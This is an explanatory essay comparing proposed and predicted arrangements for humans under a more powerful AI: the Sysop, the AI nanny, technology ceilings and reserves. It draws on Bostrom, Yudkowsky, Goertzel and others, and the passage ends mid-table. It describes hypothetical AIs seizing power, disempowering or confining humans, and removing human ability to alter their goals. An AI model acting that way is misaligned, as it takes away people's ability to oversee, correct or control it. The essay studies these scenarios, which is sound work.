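# Technology ceilings, guardian AIs and reserves: how humans might live under a more powerful AI

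## What arrangements are proposed for humans living beside a more powerful AI?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Discussion of what would happen to people living beside one often centres on two outcomes: humans keep control of it, or it wipes them out. A smaller body of writing, going back at least to 2001, describes outcomes between these two. In these scenarios people survive and may live well, running their own local affairs, but a more powerful AI keeps them within limits they cannot change.

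Four arrangements recur: the Sysop, the AI nanny, the enforced technology ceiling and the reserve. Some have been defended as proposals, while others are predictions of what an AI might do after taking power. All four draw on a few ideas about how humans could lose power to machines.

### Losing power without dying out

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, give the example of engineers who tell a very capable machine to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. The machine might follow this instruction by altering people's brains until they want only what is easy to supply, a result nobody asked for. A powerful AI could cause human extinction merely by being indifferent to human survival, without any malice.

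Current methods make this hard to rule out. An AI's goals come from a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, not from code that engineers write line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can give the system a particular goal by editing those numbers by hand.

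The usual argument for expecting such an AI to take power is that money, computers and political influence help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all have reason to gather them. Bales (2024) sets out this argument in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* but does not fully accept it, and guesses that AIs will not seek power insatiably. Bales then asks what humans would lose if an AI did take power.

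Disempowerment means that humanity can no longer decide its own future, even if people survive and live well. Bales distinguishes three kinds. Domination is illegitimate power over people, for instance power that its holder can use without regard to their interests. A basketball coach has power over players who have consented to the training, but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ordinary means of building a good life, such as food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's collective loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

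One kind can occur without the others. People on a prosperous island could elect a mayor, raise children and never see a robot, while AIs decide what happens to the rest of the planet. The islanders would have every means to a good life but no say in where civilisation goes. Whether the AIs also dominate them depends partly on which account of domination one accepts. Bales draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that power can dominate people even if its holder never uses it. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, and the islanders would lack it from the start.

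### The singleton

Most of these scenarios end with what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. It need not be uniform or intrusive. Bostrom imagines a machine that the people living under it hardly notice, because it enforces a few background conditions and leaves a great variety of people to pursue their own ends. Local self-government, a community's power to make its own rules within limits that someone else has set, has a place in these scenarios only because a singleton could be this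 permissive.

When one country stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, and better ideas come in from abroad. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so none of these correctives would work on it. Bostrom adds that such a singleton might be stable for ever if it had good enough surveillance and security technology. A state of affairs that has become very hard to change, possibly for ever, is called lock-in.

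### Four arrangements and where they come from

The Sysop (short for "system operator"), from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), is a superintelligence that runs all the matter in the Solar System much as an operating system runs a computer. People could do nearly anything with the matter they controlled, but an attempt to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail.

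In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) imagined a more modest machine than the Sysop. The AI nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to build something better, and would cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The Sysop and the nanny are both guardian AIs, powerful enough to enforce limits on people and to protect them from one another and from dangerous technology.

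A technology ceiling is an enforced limit on what technology a population may develop or use. Humans could agree on one among themselves. For example, under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used in training. An AI in power could also impose a ceiling on humans for its own reasons.

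A reserve is a place, or a share of resources, that a more powerful AI leaves to humans. In the cases that matter most here, the AI has already taken the rest. Whether it leaves anything depends on how strongly it is motivated to keep people alive compared with what it would have to give up to do so, a comparison made in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

Humans would create the Sysop, the nanny and the agreed ceiling on purpose. The reserve and the imposed ceiling would come from an AI that already held power, whether or not any human wanted them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, including one of each kind. In "Gatekeeper", people create a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the creation of another one while interfering as little as possible. In "Zookeeper", an omnipotent AI keeps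 some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

Proposals and predictions overlap somewhat. In Yudkowsky's plan, programmers would build a well-meaning AI rather than install a Sysop themselves. Yudkowsky expected that AI to conclude from the facts that a Sysop was needed, so the Sysop is partly a prediction too. Proposals and predictions can also describe similar places. Yudkowsky's sketch includes Old Earth as a possible refuge for people who prefer to stay biological, and to someone living there it might look a lot like a reserve. Unlike in a reserve, however, everyone on Old Earth would have been offered a share of the Solar System and turned it down.

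The agreed ceiling is an outlier for another reason. It is meant to prevent a superintelligence from existing until people can build one safely, so people under it would be subject to inspections but would not live beside a more powerful AI. It is included here because a guardian AI would have to enforce a similar ceiling.

### Four questions to ask of each

The arrangements can be compared by who sets the limits, what the limits forbid, who enforces them and who can change them. Those who set the limits may not be able to change them later. In Goertzel's proposal, the designers would choose the "nanny" AI's goals but would also build in a strong inhibition against altering those goals. Once the AI was running, the designers could only make suggestions to it.

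| Arrangement | Who sets the limits | What they forbid | Who enforces them | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | The AI, reasoning from the values its makers gave it | Attacking, coercing or abusing others | The AI, through its control of matter | The AI, if it came to expect better results from another system |
| AI nanny | Its human designers | Technology that threatens the nanny's goals | The AI, with surveillance and robots | The nanny, if human advice persuades it that it has misread its goals; after the handover, its successor |
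| Agreed ceiling | The states that sign | Large training runs and some AI research | Inspectors, backed by the states | The states |
| Imposed ceiling | The AI in power | Whatever the AI treats as a threat | The AI | The AI |
| Reserve | The AI in power | Taking resources beyond the reserve, and probably building a rival | The AI | The AI |

### Why a small town could not train its own AI

Nearly every proposed arrangement forbids people to build a rival AI, meaning one that could challenge the ruling AI or guardian.

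A hypothetical town of 9,000 people has a hydroelectric dam and a municipal data centre. The centre's 1,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies used heavily in the early 2020s, run the hospital's records and a tutoring program. The council votes to train the town's own AI because residents are tired of depending on outsiders' systems. This seems clearly a matter for local self-government.

It would not stay local, because the town's thousand chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 23 days, if each chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 chips to be kept together outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips were worth roughly $500,000 in 2025 and would need about four years to reach the limit. The town could therefore keep its data centre only under monitoring, and even then a training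 run past the limit would be illegal.

The council means no harm, but it cannot be sure what goals training will give its AI. The AI also might not stay small. If it turned out to be good at AI research, it could help design its own successors, and it would be easy to copy. A militia or a chemical plant in the same town might hurt the neighbours, but it could hardly overthrow a superintelligent guardian. A rival AI might, and then nobody would be left to enforce the guardian's other limits, such as a ban on home-made plagues.

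Several designs that otherwise have little in common let the governing system block threats to its control. Goertzel's nanny has a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. Tegmark's Gatekeeper exists only to prevent a rival. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes the power to prevent such threats.

An AI that had seized power would have the same reason to stop the town, and less reason to do it gently. Scher and colleagues mention preventing humans from making powerful competing AIs as one motive an AI might have for killing everyone, as does the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* Another essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, suggests that AIs with only minimal concern for humanity might keep it alive indefinitely if doing so took very few resources and was completely safe for them, which it would not be if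 the reserve contained an unwatched data centre.

The rule also tends to expand to cover research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if a treaty controls only computing power, AI progress continues through better data and algorithms. The treaty's drafters therefore have a reason to restrict some research as well, possibly including work on decentralised training, which might let people evade the inspectors. The town would still decide its own taxes, school timetable and planning rules, but a mathematician living there might not be free to work on every problem.

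A few designs do not need the ban. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, survey ways of making every AI on Earth safe. One is a first AI that is only "reactive", which lets other AIs appear and limits the danger they pose. They also discuss a net of many AIs that together keep any single one from growing without limit. Under either scheme, the town might get its model, with something stronger watching it.

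### When survival still counts as a catastrophe

Bostrom's later work on existential risk gives a reason to think that humanity as a whole might suffer a disaster if it gave up its data centres, even though a single town that did so and kept everything else would not obviously suffer one. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) counts two kinds of event as existential catastrophes: the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The second kind is relevant here because it concerns what life could have become, and so can happen even if people are content.

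Bostrom sorts the possibilities by whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", roughly the point at which its productivity and its control over nature are close to the most that is feasible. There are four classes:

- Extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
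- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects, and later events ruin those prospects for good.

A technology ceiling that nobody could ever lift looks like permanent stagnation, even if life under it is pleasant. A reserve fits flawed realisation better, since the AI may well reach technological maturity while humans keep a small part of the result. A Sysop that began well and went wrong centuries later would be subsequent ruination.

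The AI nanny is harder to classify because it could be temporary or permanent. Goertzel considered permanent or very long constraints on new technology undesirable and intended the nanny as a delay. But his follow-up article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a nanny that would hold off the Singularity, the arrival of dramatically superhuman AI, forever. That version would be a permanent ceiling on technology, though it might be hard to tell apart from the temporary one during the first 200 years.

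Turchin and colleagues grade outcomes on five levels of human well-being. At the lowest level, at least one person survives, perhaps in an AI's "zoo". They call this unacceptable. At the fourth level, civilisation is much like today's but with its diseases cured, probably under some type of AI nanny. They accept this outcome, even though they read Bostrom as counting anything below the full realisation of human potential as an existential risk.

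Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which arguably includes an AI that people built. If the ruling AI went on to do things of great value, a world in which humans had only a reserve might therefore not count as an existential catastrophe. That judgement would be about the future as a whole, and the humans in the reserve would still be just as disenfranchised.

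## How would a Sysop keep the peace, and what would it forbid?

The Sysop is the most ambitious of the four arrangements, since it would need neither police nor robots to stop a forbidden act.

Yudkowsky developed the idea on an email list founded in 1991 by the Extropians, who hoped to overcome natural human limits with technology. They were an unlikely audience for a machine that would run everything, since their principles, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, included "spontaneous order", meaning decentralised and voluntary cooperation.

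### One operating system for all matter

*Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, March 2000) contains an early version of the Sysop idea. Yudkowsky was arguing with a mailing list member called den Otter, who expected advanced technology to kill everyone sooner or later. Den Otter wanted a group of people to upload together, moving their minds onto computers where they could keep improving until they were superintelligent. Yudkowsky proposed building a "Sysop Mind" instead. It would let den Otter upload and upgrade, but would not let the resulting "OtterMind" harm anyone.

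For this to work, the Sysop would have to stay more intelligent than any mind it guarded. It would also need either overwhelming physical defences or a barrier between other minds and the physical world. Yudkowsky thought the barrier more likely and called it a "Sysop API". An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another. On an ordinary computer, a program saves a file by sending a request to the operating system, which checks the program's permissions and then either writes the file or returns an error. An OtterMind that wanted to move an asteroid would likewise have to send a request to the Sysop.

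Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel constricting. *Creating Friendly AI* suggests a transparent interface for people who dislike the appearance of interference. They would notice nothing until they tried something like the laser attack on a neighbour's house, when they would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky conceded that this sounded like a child's fantasy, and meant it only to show that an all-powerful system need not meddle.

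One person on the list hoped that the ban on harming others would exempt self-defence, because otherwise the OtterMind would be defenceless. The lack of an exemption would hardly matter while the Sysop worked, since the API would stop the attacker too. But if the Sysop failed or turned on people, they would have no means of resisting it.

The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* calls a Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself." The glossary says it would refuse, for example, to kill someone for you, let you use more than your share of the Solar System's resources, or upload or upgrade a person against their will. Otherwise it would do whatever people asked, including making them superintelligent.

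Communities might also run what Yudkowsky called "Sysop skins", virtual operating systems that sit on top of the real one. One community might choose a skin in which nobody ages, and another a skin in which nothing invented after 1950 works. But the underlying system would intervene if someone designed a skin that let its owner create and abuse a conscious being. Local self-government would be real, at least for people who had chosen their skin, but children born inside one would be a harder case. Yudkowsky strongly doubted that the future would look like this, mainly because it did not seem strange enough.

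### Flipping through the deck

Yudkowsky used Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* to consider why there should be a single system at all. Most people in the novel are uploads living in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that hold trillions of minds. The polises are at peace with one another, but Yudkowsky thought the novel did not explain why.

If every new superintelligence founded its own polis, people could live under whichever AI fit their own definition of a good one. Most of these AIs might be good, and a few might be cruel to their own inhabitants but leave outsiders alone. Eventually, though, one would attack and consume everyone in the Solar System who was not already protected by another superintelligence's impregnable defences. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears.

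Yudkowsky gave no numbers for this argument, but a simple example illustrates it. If each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others, the chance of no aggressor among *n* AIs is 0.99 to the power *n*. That is about 90% for ten AIs, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. Making each AI safer only delays the result. At a risk of 0.1% per AI, the chance of no aggressor is 37% for 1,000 AIs and falls below 1% at about 4,600.

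Much depends on the word "independently", because AIs differ from a pack of cards in two ways. Their makers may copy one another's methods, so that the AIs tend to be safe or dangerous together. Makers may also learn from earlier AIs and make later ones safer. The table shows how much these differences matter, starting in each case from an average risk of 1% for the first AI.

| Assumption | No aggressor after 100 AIs | No aggressor after 500 AIs |
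|---|---|---|
| Every AI carries an independent 1% risk | 37% | 0.7% |
| The risk falls by a hundredth of its value with each new AI | 53% | 37% |
| A shared method is either perfectly safe or carries a 2% risk per AI, with even odds | 57% | 50% |
| All the AIs are copies, so all are aggressors or none are | 99% | 99% |

In the second row the chance never drops much below 37%, however many AIs people build, because the later ones add almost no risk. So "sooner or later" does not follow from the number of AIs alone. It follows if the risk per AI stays above some minimum, for instance because somebody careless or malicious will always have enough computing power. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption about people that probability alone can't establish.

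The argument is weaker if only a few careful groups ever build AIs. It also ignores the AIs that already exist when a new one arrives. If the 200th AI were an aggressor, the 199 earlier ones would have a head start and might protect the undefended as well as themselves. But to stop the next aggressor before it attacked, they would have to watch everyone who might build one, and together they would then be acting as something close to a Sysop.

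The appeal of a Sysop is that people would take the risk of creating a superintelligence only once. This helps only if the Sysop is about as safe as any other superintelligence. *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave a trusted Sysop perhaps a 30% chance of working, compared with 0.1% if a thousand would-be superintelligences fought it out in space. The 0.1% is each contender's chance of being the one winner among a thousand. It is the right figure for a mailing list member wondering how to stay alive, but it is not the chance that humanity survives in some form.

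The same post rejects the obvious alternatives. Leaving the planet might save you from a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of atoms), but no distance, even to the Andromeda galaxy, would save you from a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky also thought mutually assured destruction would fail. When a list member offered to serve personally as the peace pact, he refused, arguing that nobody could inspect or trust a human being's source code.

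### The hell polis

Yudkowsky thought that perfect defences would be even worse. They would protect each polis from aggressors, but a ruling class inside an unbreakable polis could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could ever intervene.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know whether attack or defence would prove stronger, but the two arguments cover both cases. If attack is stronger, one aggressor endangers everyone. If defence is stronger, no one can rescue the victims in a hell polis. A Sysop avoids both outcomes, provided it is in place before anyone builds an unbreakable polis.

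The hell polis argument also requires a much more intrusive Sysop than the card deck argument does. A Sysop could prevent wars by policing only the space between polises, but to prevent torture it would have to look inside them, and inside other computers too. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions someone making "a tormentable AI on their home computer" as something the Sysop would stop. The Sysop would therefore have to examine every computation and judge which programs can suffer. If it judged too cautiously, it might forbid a harmless game with convincing villains. Someone who thinks that freedom includes private computing, or that a sealed community is nobody else's business, could accept the card deck argument and still reject the hell polis argument.

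Yudkowsky argued that humans abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that a designed mind need not have the same tendency. This was his answer to the objection, which most people share, that putting so much power in one place is reckless. But *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats "No one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim that the AI would have to investigate. If the AI found it to be true and meant well, it would favour several independent civilisations. It would do the same if it found that the misery of people who hate Sysops outweighed the misery that a Sysop would prevent.

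### Dividing up the Solar System

Yudkowsky expected the AI to develop nanotechnology as quickly as it could, then build a Sysop or turn itself into one. The Sysop would sweep Earth with microscopic machines. It would then offer everyone alive a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on Old Earth. People could also stay for a while to think about it. Because the offer would come after the sweep, even people who turned down the share could not opt out of the Sysop.

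The shares would be equal because a superintelligence with nanotechnology would have no use for anyone's money. They would also be fixed, because uploads could copy themselves very fast. If the Sysop redivided everything whenever a new person appeared, someone who doubled in number every second would outnumber the other six billion people after 33 seconds, and everyone else's share would have shrunk by more than half.

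Yudkowsky's solution was to divide the Solar System once, among the people alive at the time, and to keep track of ownership from then on. Anyone creating a new person would have to give that person at least one "Minimum Living Space", which might be enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe. An owner with 1,000 of these spaces could create 999 people and keep one. If each of the 999 got only the minimum, none of them could create anyone until they acquired more.

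Nobody would be destitute under this rule, but it would permanently divide people who were alive on the day of the division from people who came later, whose wealth would depend on whoever made them. Yudkowsky offered the scheme only to show that the copying problem had at least one solution, and said there might be a more obvious one.

The hypothetical town with the data centre could probably train its own AI under a Sysop, because the Sysop could let the AI exist and still prevent it from attacking anyone. If the AI were conscious, however, the council would presumably owe it a Minimum Living Space, and might have to treat it as a resident rather than a municipal service.

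### Old Earth

Yudkowsky called people who would choose to stay within human limits and twentieth-century technology "pedestrians", a term he borrowed from an acquaintance. In the analogy, walking is slower, less comfortable and less sensible than driving, but pedestrians have rights, and drivers may not run them over.

Yudkowsky thought it fair to leave them the whole planet if the fraction of humanity that stayed was at least as large as Earth's fraction of the Solar System's mass. Earth makes up about three millionths of that mass, nearly all of which is in the Sun, so 18,000 people out of six billion would have been enough. If only the planets are counted, the figure rises to about 13 million, or about one person in 450.

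The Sysop would operate on Old Earth too, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", to make sure nobody started a hell polis there or absorbed the other refugees. Pedestrians would therefore escape the new technology but still live under the Sysop. Yudkowsky did not present the refuge as a plan, and wrote that it would happen only if people wanted it.

### The argument of August 2001

Two months after the document came out, Brian Atkins defended the Sysop on the Extropians' mailing list. Atkins belonged to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow. He argued that someone would eventually have to control matter, and that a single catastrophe with nanotechology or AI could kill everyone. He asked what stable state was possible other than a Sysop or total death.

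Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, replied that "stable states are dead states". In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* (2001), he preferred a society that never settles down, in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. Atkins (2001), in a reply with the same title, compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which rules out certain things without limiting what people build on it.

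Sandberg's most technical objection was that some threats are probably undecidable, meaning that no finite amount of computing could determine whether they are dangerous. Similarly, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. Faced with such threats, a Sysop would have to choose between confining people to the things it could check and letting some unknown dangers through. Atkins asked for an example and answered that the Sysop could simulate anything it met, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop.

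Simulation does not really meet the objection, because a machine that has done no harm in a trillion simulated steps may do some on the next. But a Sysop with an API might not need to predict the machine's behaviour, because it could let the machine run and refuse any harmful request. Sandberg's objection is stronger when a plan consists of a thousand steps that each look innocent, or when something is dangerous to examine. Sandberg specifically raised the second case: the Sysop might run into something lethal while looking for threats, and people might die because it had not let them scatter. Atkins replied that the Sysop would warn everyone, but a warning would be of little use to people who had relied on the Sysop for all their defences.

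Another objection concerned the resources needed to watch everybody. Sandberg argued that an enlightened despot cannot exist because no ruler can know what everyone wants. A 1999 post on the same list had already pointed out that a large bureaucracy would not help, since it would only add human failings to the problem. A Sysop would have to process about as much information as the whole society, and would have to grow whenever the society grew more complex. Either growth would stop, or society would end up inside a system that used most of its resources to monitor itself.

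Atkins thought the Sysop needed to match only the most complex single mind under its care. It would study each new thing once, store the "recipe", and send copies of itself wherever people went. Running it would then be a steady overhead, like electricity or government.

Neither of them gave figures, and the answer depends on what the Sysop has to check. If it checks individuals, ten times as many people means ten times as much work, so the overhead stays at the same fraction. If it has to check how each pair of people might affect each other, the work grows far faster. 1,000 people form about half a million pairs, and 10,000 people form about 50 million. Stored recipes would help with things that repeat, but less with minds that keep redesigning themselves. Atkins's standard was slightly looser than the one Yudkowsky set in 2000, which required the Sysop to be more intelligent than the minds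 it guarded. It is hard to see how a Sysop could keep that lead while helping everyone become as intelligent as they liked, unless it kept growing too.

Sandberg also questioned the premise that some technologies are so instantly devastating that as few beings as possible should handle them. Atkins replied that the Sysop would restrict harmful uses rather than the technologies themselves, and that even an accident that killed 100,000 people would be unacceptable. This reply seems to me the weakest.

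Sandberg's society of emerging countermeasures would be best at handling ordinary accidents, because people would survive to learn from them. The case for control over all matter depends on there being at least one kind of accident that would leave nobody to learn. Atkins came closer to making that case by noting that humanity's survival of nuclear weapons so far did not show that it would survive six billion people with far greater powers.

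Sandberg also warned that critics would use the Sysop to portray its supporters as people who wanted a computer to rule the world. Atkins replied that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier and now used the term "Transition Guide". In *Creating Friendly AI*, the Transition Guide is the AI that leads humanity through the arrival of superintelligence and decides, among other things, whether a Sysop is needed. The new term therefore shifted attention from the outcome to the AI that would choose it.

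### What Yudkowsky wrote later

Yudkowsky publicly abandoned the Sysop Scenario in December 2001, after another list member described a future in which progress depended on "overlords" being willing to grant favours. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, answered in capital letters that the Sysop had nothing to do with the institute or with Friendly AI, and then wrote, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He did so because he had concluded that a substantial minority of people could not hear about a Sysop without picturing a tribal chief, and he was tired of arguing with them, not because anyone had refuted the scenario.

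A companion post, which Yudkowsky forwarded to the list the same day, explains that if a superintelligence has no wish to boss people around, its motives can protect them as reliably as a physical law. A Sysop would take no more interest in people's sex lives than gravity does. Yudkowsky compared this with Gordon Worley's "Unix" scenario, in which the underlying system enforces similar rules but has no conscious mind. He found Worley's version less plausible but less likely to frighten people.

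The comparison with physics assumes that the programmers have succeeded, whereas gravity never depended on anyone programming it correctly. Atkins had also seen an advantage in a Sysop being able to change its mind if it found a better system. Its rules might then change even if its motives stayed fixed, and the people living under those rules would still have no say. The comparison also doesn't settle the dispute over whether power over people limits their freedom even when nobody uses it.

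By 2004 Yudkowsky was less sure about the rules themselves. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", and should act where those wishes agree. The result might resemble a Sysop. Yudkowsky imagined background rules that would work like laws of nature and be few enough for one person to learn. In a later essay, *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky similarly argued that one person should be able to read all of human law in a month with normal sleep.

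But the 2004 proposal does not guarantee the rule that had justified the Sysop. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after the extrapolation, they might approve a rule that let anyone with computing power create innocent beings and torture them, which would make the hell polis legal, since the rule would not harm the voters themselves. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility. He guessed that humanity would adopt a bill of rights to prevent it, but refused to write one into the AI because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. The safeguard might instead be a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off, but could not edit the outcome.

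Yudkowsky left even this open because humanity could start with a collective decision and choose strict individual rights afterwards. If programmers built in individual rights from the start, nobody could undo the choice, and any mistake in the details would be permanent. The same objection applies to a Sysop with fixed rules of citizenship.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also retreated from the idea that nobody should ever affect anybody else without consent. Yudkowsky had once been a "protected memory" libertarian, a term taken from the operating system feature that stops one program from altering another's data, but came to think that a world without any such contact would lose much of human nature. Yudkowsky now hoped for a temporary system that would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", which is closer to the time-limited guardian that Goertzel later proposed.

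*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others edited, says the 2004 idea should be tried with a very advanced AI only by people who are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals. Yudkowsky no longer thinks anyone is close to meeting that condition. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) is a blog post by someone who recalls hearing Yudkowsky propose a global Sysop to an audience of five in about 2001. It contrasts that talk with his current campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

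## How would an AI nanny hold technology back, and would it step down?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wrote in 2011 that he wanted the full Singularity "yesterday". This made it awkward for him to propose an AI that would postpone it, and he came round to the idea over about seven years.

### From Big Brother to nanny

The AI nanny began as "AI Big Brother", the less attractive of two options in Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). The other, "AI Buddha", would improve itself without limit, guided by the values of joy, growth and choice. Big Brother, which Goertzel also called the "Singularity Steward", would be a dictator built for stability. It would keep human life roughly as it was, with less disease and hunger, and would stop anyone from developing technology that might kill everyone.

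The Steward would need to be very good at finding plotters in surveillance data. Goertzel suggested it might also work with human scientists to scan brains worldwide in real time. It would look for murderous thoughts, and for thoughts about self-modifying AI or machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. In an extreme case, it might alter the brains of AI researchers who were determined to launch the Singularity in their own way. Goertzel still thought life under the Steward could be close to utopian. People who no longer had to worry about money might live in small city-states with others like themselves, and put their ambition into mathematics, music and art.

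He tentatively preferred the Buddha. He planned to experiment first with AIs below human level, and to build the Steward only if the results made self-improving AI look too dangerous.

By 2011 Goertzel had moved towards the idea of a guardian AI, mostly because he had ruled out the alternatives. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted people to give up only the most dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce this without something like a nanny. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence that would stay friendly while it redesigned itself, but nobody knew how to build one. Goertzel compared the nanny to government, and thought both were odious but necessary.

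The AI nanny is partly a forecast, although most discussion treats it as a proposal. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity occurred in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people, or human-level AIs, had chosen not to bring one about. In 2012, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* offered the nanny as one plausible way for that to happen.

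### The machine and its seven goals

Goertzel wanted the nanny to be only somewhat more intelligent than humans, though he said this might mean as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would control surveillance systems, robots, robot factories, self-driving cars, and the automation systems in homes and offices.

In 2004, Goertzel thought it natural for the Steward to depend on humans for its survival, which would have given people some power over it. The robot factories would end that dependence, because the nanny could use them to build and repair its own robots.

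The nanny would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve an explicit set of goals, including these seven:

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against changing its own intelligence quickly
- a mandate to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, housing and computers
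- a mandate to prevent technologies that might stop it from achieving its other goals
- a strong inhibition against acts whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about them in advance
- a mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals

With no list of banned technologies, the nanny would have to work out for itself what threatened its goals. For instance, if the hypothetical town with 1,000 chips began to train an AI, the nanny might notice the data centre's electricity use, infer what the town was doing, estimate whether the result could become a rival, and cut the power.

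The rule against unpopular acts would do little to protect the town. It covers only acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose, and the town's 9,000 residents are about one in 900,000 of the world's population. Goertzel did not say how large a strong majority is. If it means two thirds, the nanny could do things that 60% of humanity opposed. The nanny would not have to hold a vote, because it would predict for itself what people would oppose. It could also influence their views through the robot teachers on Goertzel's list.

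He presented this as a rough sketch of a class of machines, but any real version would need some way to rank the goals, because they can conflict. For example, a strong majority might one day want a technology that the nanny has a mandate to prevent.

### Testing the premises

Goertzel's argument has four factual premises and one about values.

Goertzel's argument for an AI nanny begins with the claim that halting the advance of technology is impractical. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expected China and Russia to see an opportunity rather than do the same. He conceded that installing a nanny would also require the most powerful governments to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011, unless one party installed it without asking permission.

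Goertzel expected governments to cooperate more easily once their leaders understood the danger. But leaders who understood it that well might also agree on a treaty limiting AI, and then they would not need a nanny. Still, governments would have to agree on a nanny only once, whereas a treaty has to survive every change of government. Building a nanny without such agreement looks worse, because, as Turchin and colleagues point out, an American AI shutting down a Chinese one could be an act of war, and even an intention to build such an AI might provoke a nuclear strike.

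Goertzel also argued that technology lets people do more and more damage with less and less money and intelligence. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists working with terrorists. Turchin and colleagues are less worried about biological weapons, which they say are harder to make and use than films suggest and would probably kill the terrorists first. This does not refute Goertzel's premise because, as he noted in 2004, a single technology that nobody can safeguard would be enough to kill everyone.

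Another premise is that people will become less and less able to monitor what others are developing. This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's reply to critics who doubted that worldwide surveillance was feasible. He said surveillance technology was advancing very fast anyway, and recommended David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, which argues that everyone will soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. If Brin is right, there will be plenty of recordings but too few minds to interpret them. A superhuman nanny could interpret them, but perhaps human police with good software could too.

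Goertzel objects to permanent or very long limits on technology because of the premise about values. Two hundred years already seems very long, though he called the number somewhat arbitrary. When someone objected that humanity might learn to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years and then have to wait another 180, he answered that nobody would die in the meantime and everyone would be having a pretty good time. But if the nanny were slow at medicine, several generations would live and die under it.

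### Is a nanny easier to build?

The remaining premise, and the most important, is Goertzel's claim that an AI nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI with a predictably high chance of bringing about a good Singularity.

Goertzel's main reason was that a nanny would not rewrite itself. An AI that makes itself vastly more intelligent has to keep the same goals through every redesign, and nobody knows how to ensure that. Making something massively more intelligent than oneself also involves some uncertainty, which he thought almost surely irreducible. He considered building the nanny "merely" a very difficult and very large engineering project, and in 2011 he thought it might take a couple of decades if people really tried.

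According to the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that building a safe AI nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a friendly superintelligence.

| Problem | Self-improving superintelligence | AI nanny |
|---|---|---|
| Stating goals that people will still endorse once a powerful AI carries them out | Must solve | Must solve |
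| Getting the AI to adopt those goals | Must solve | Must solve |
| Making it act on them in situations nobody has tested | Must solve | Must solve |
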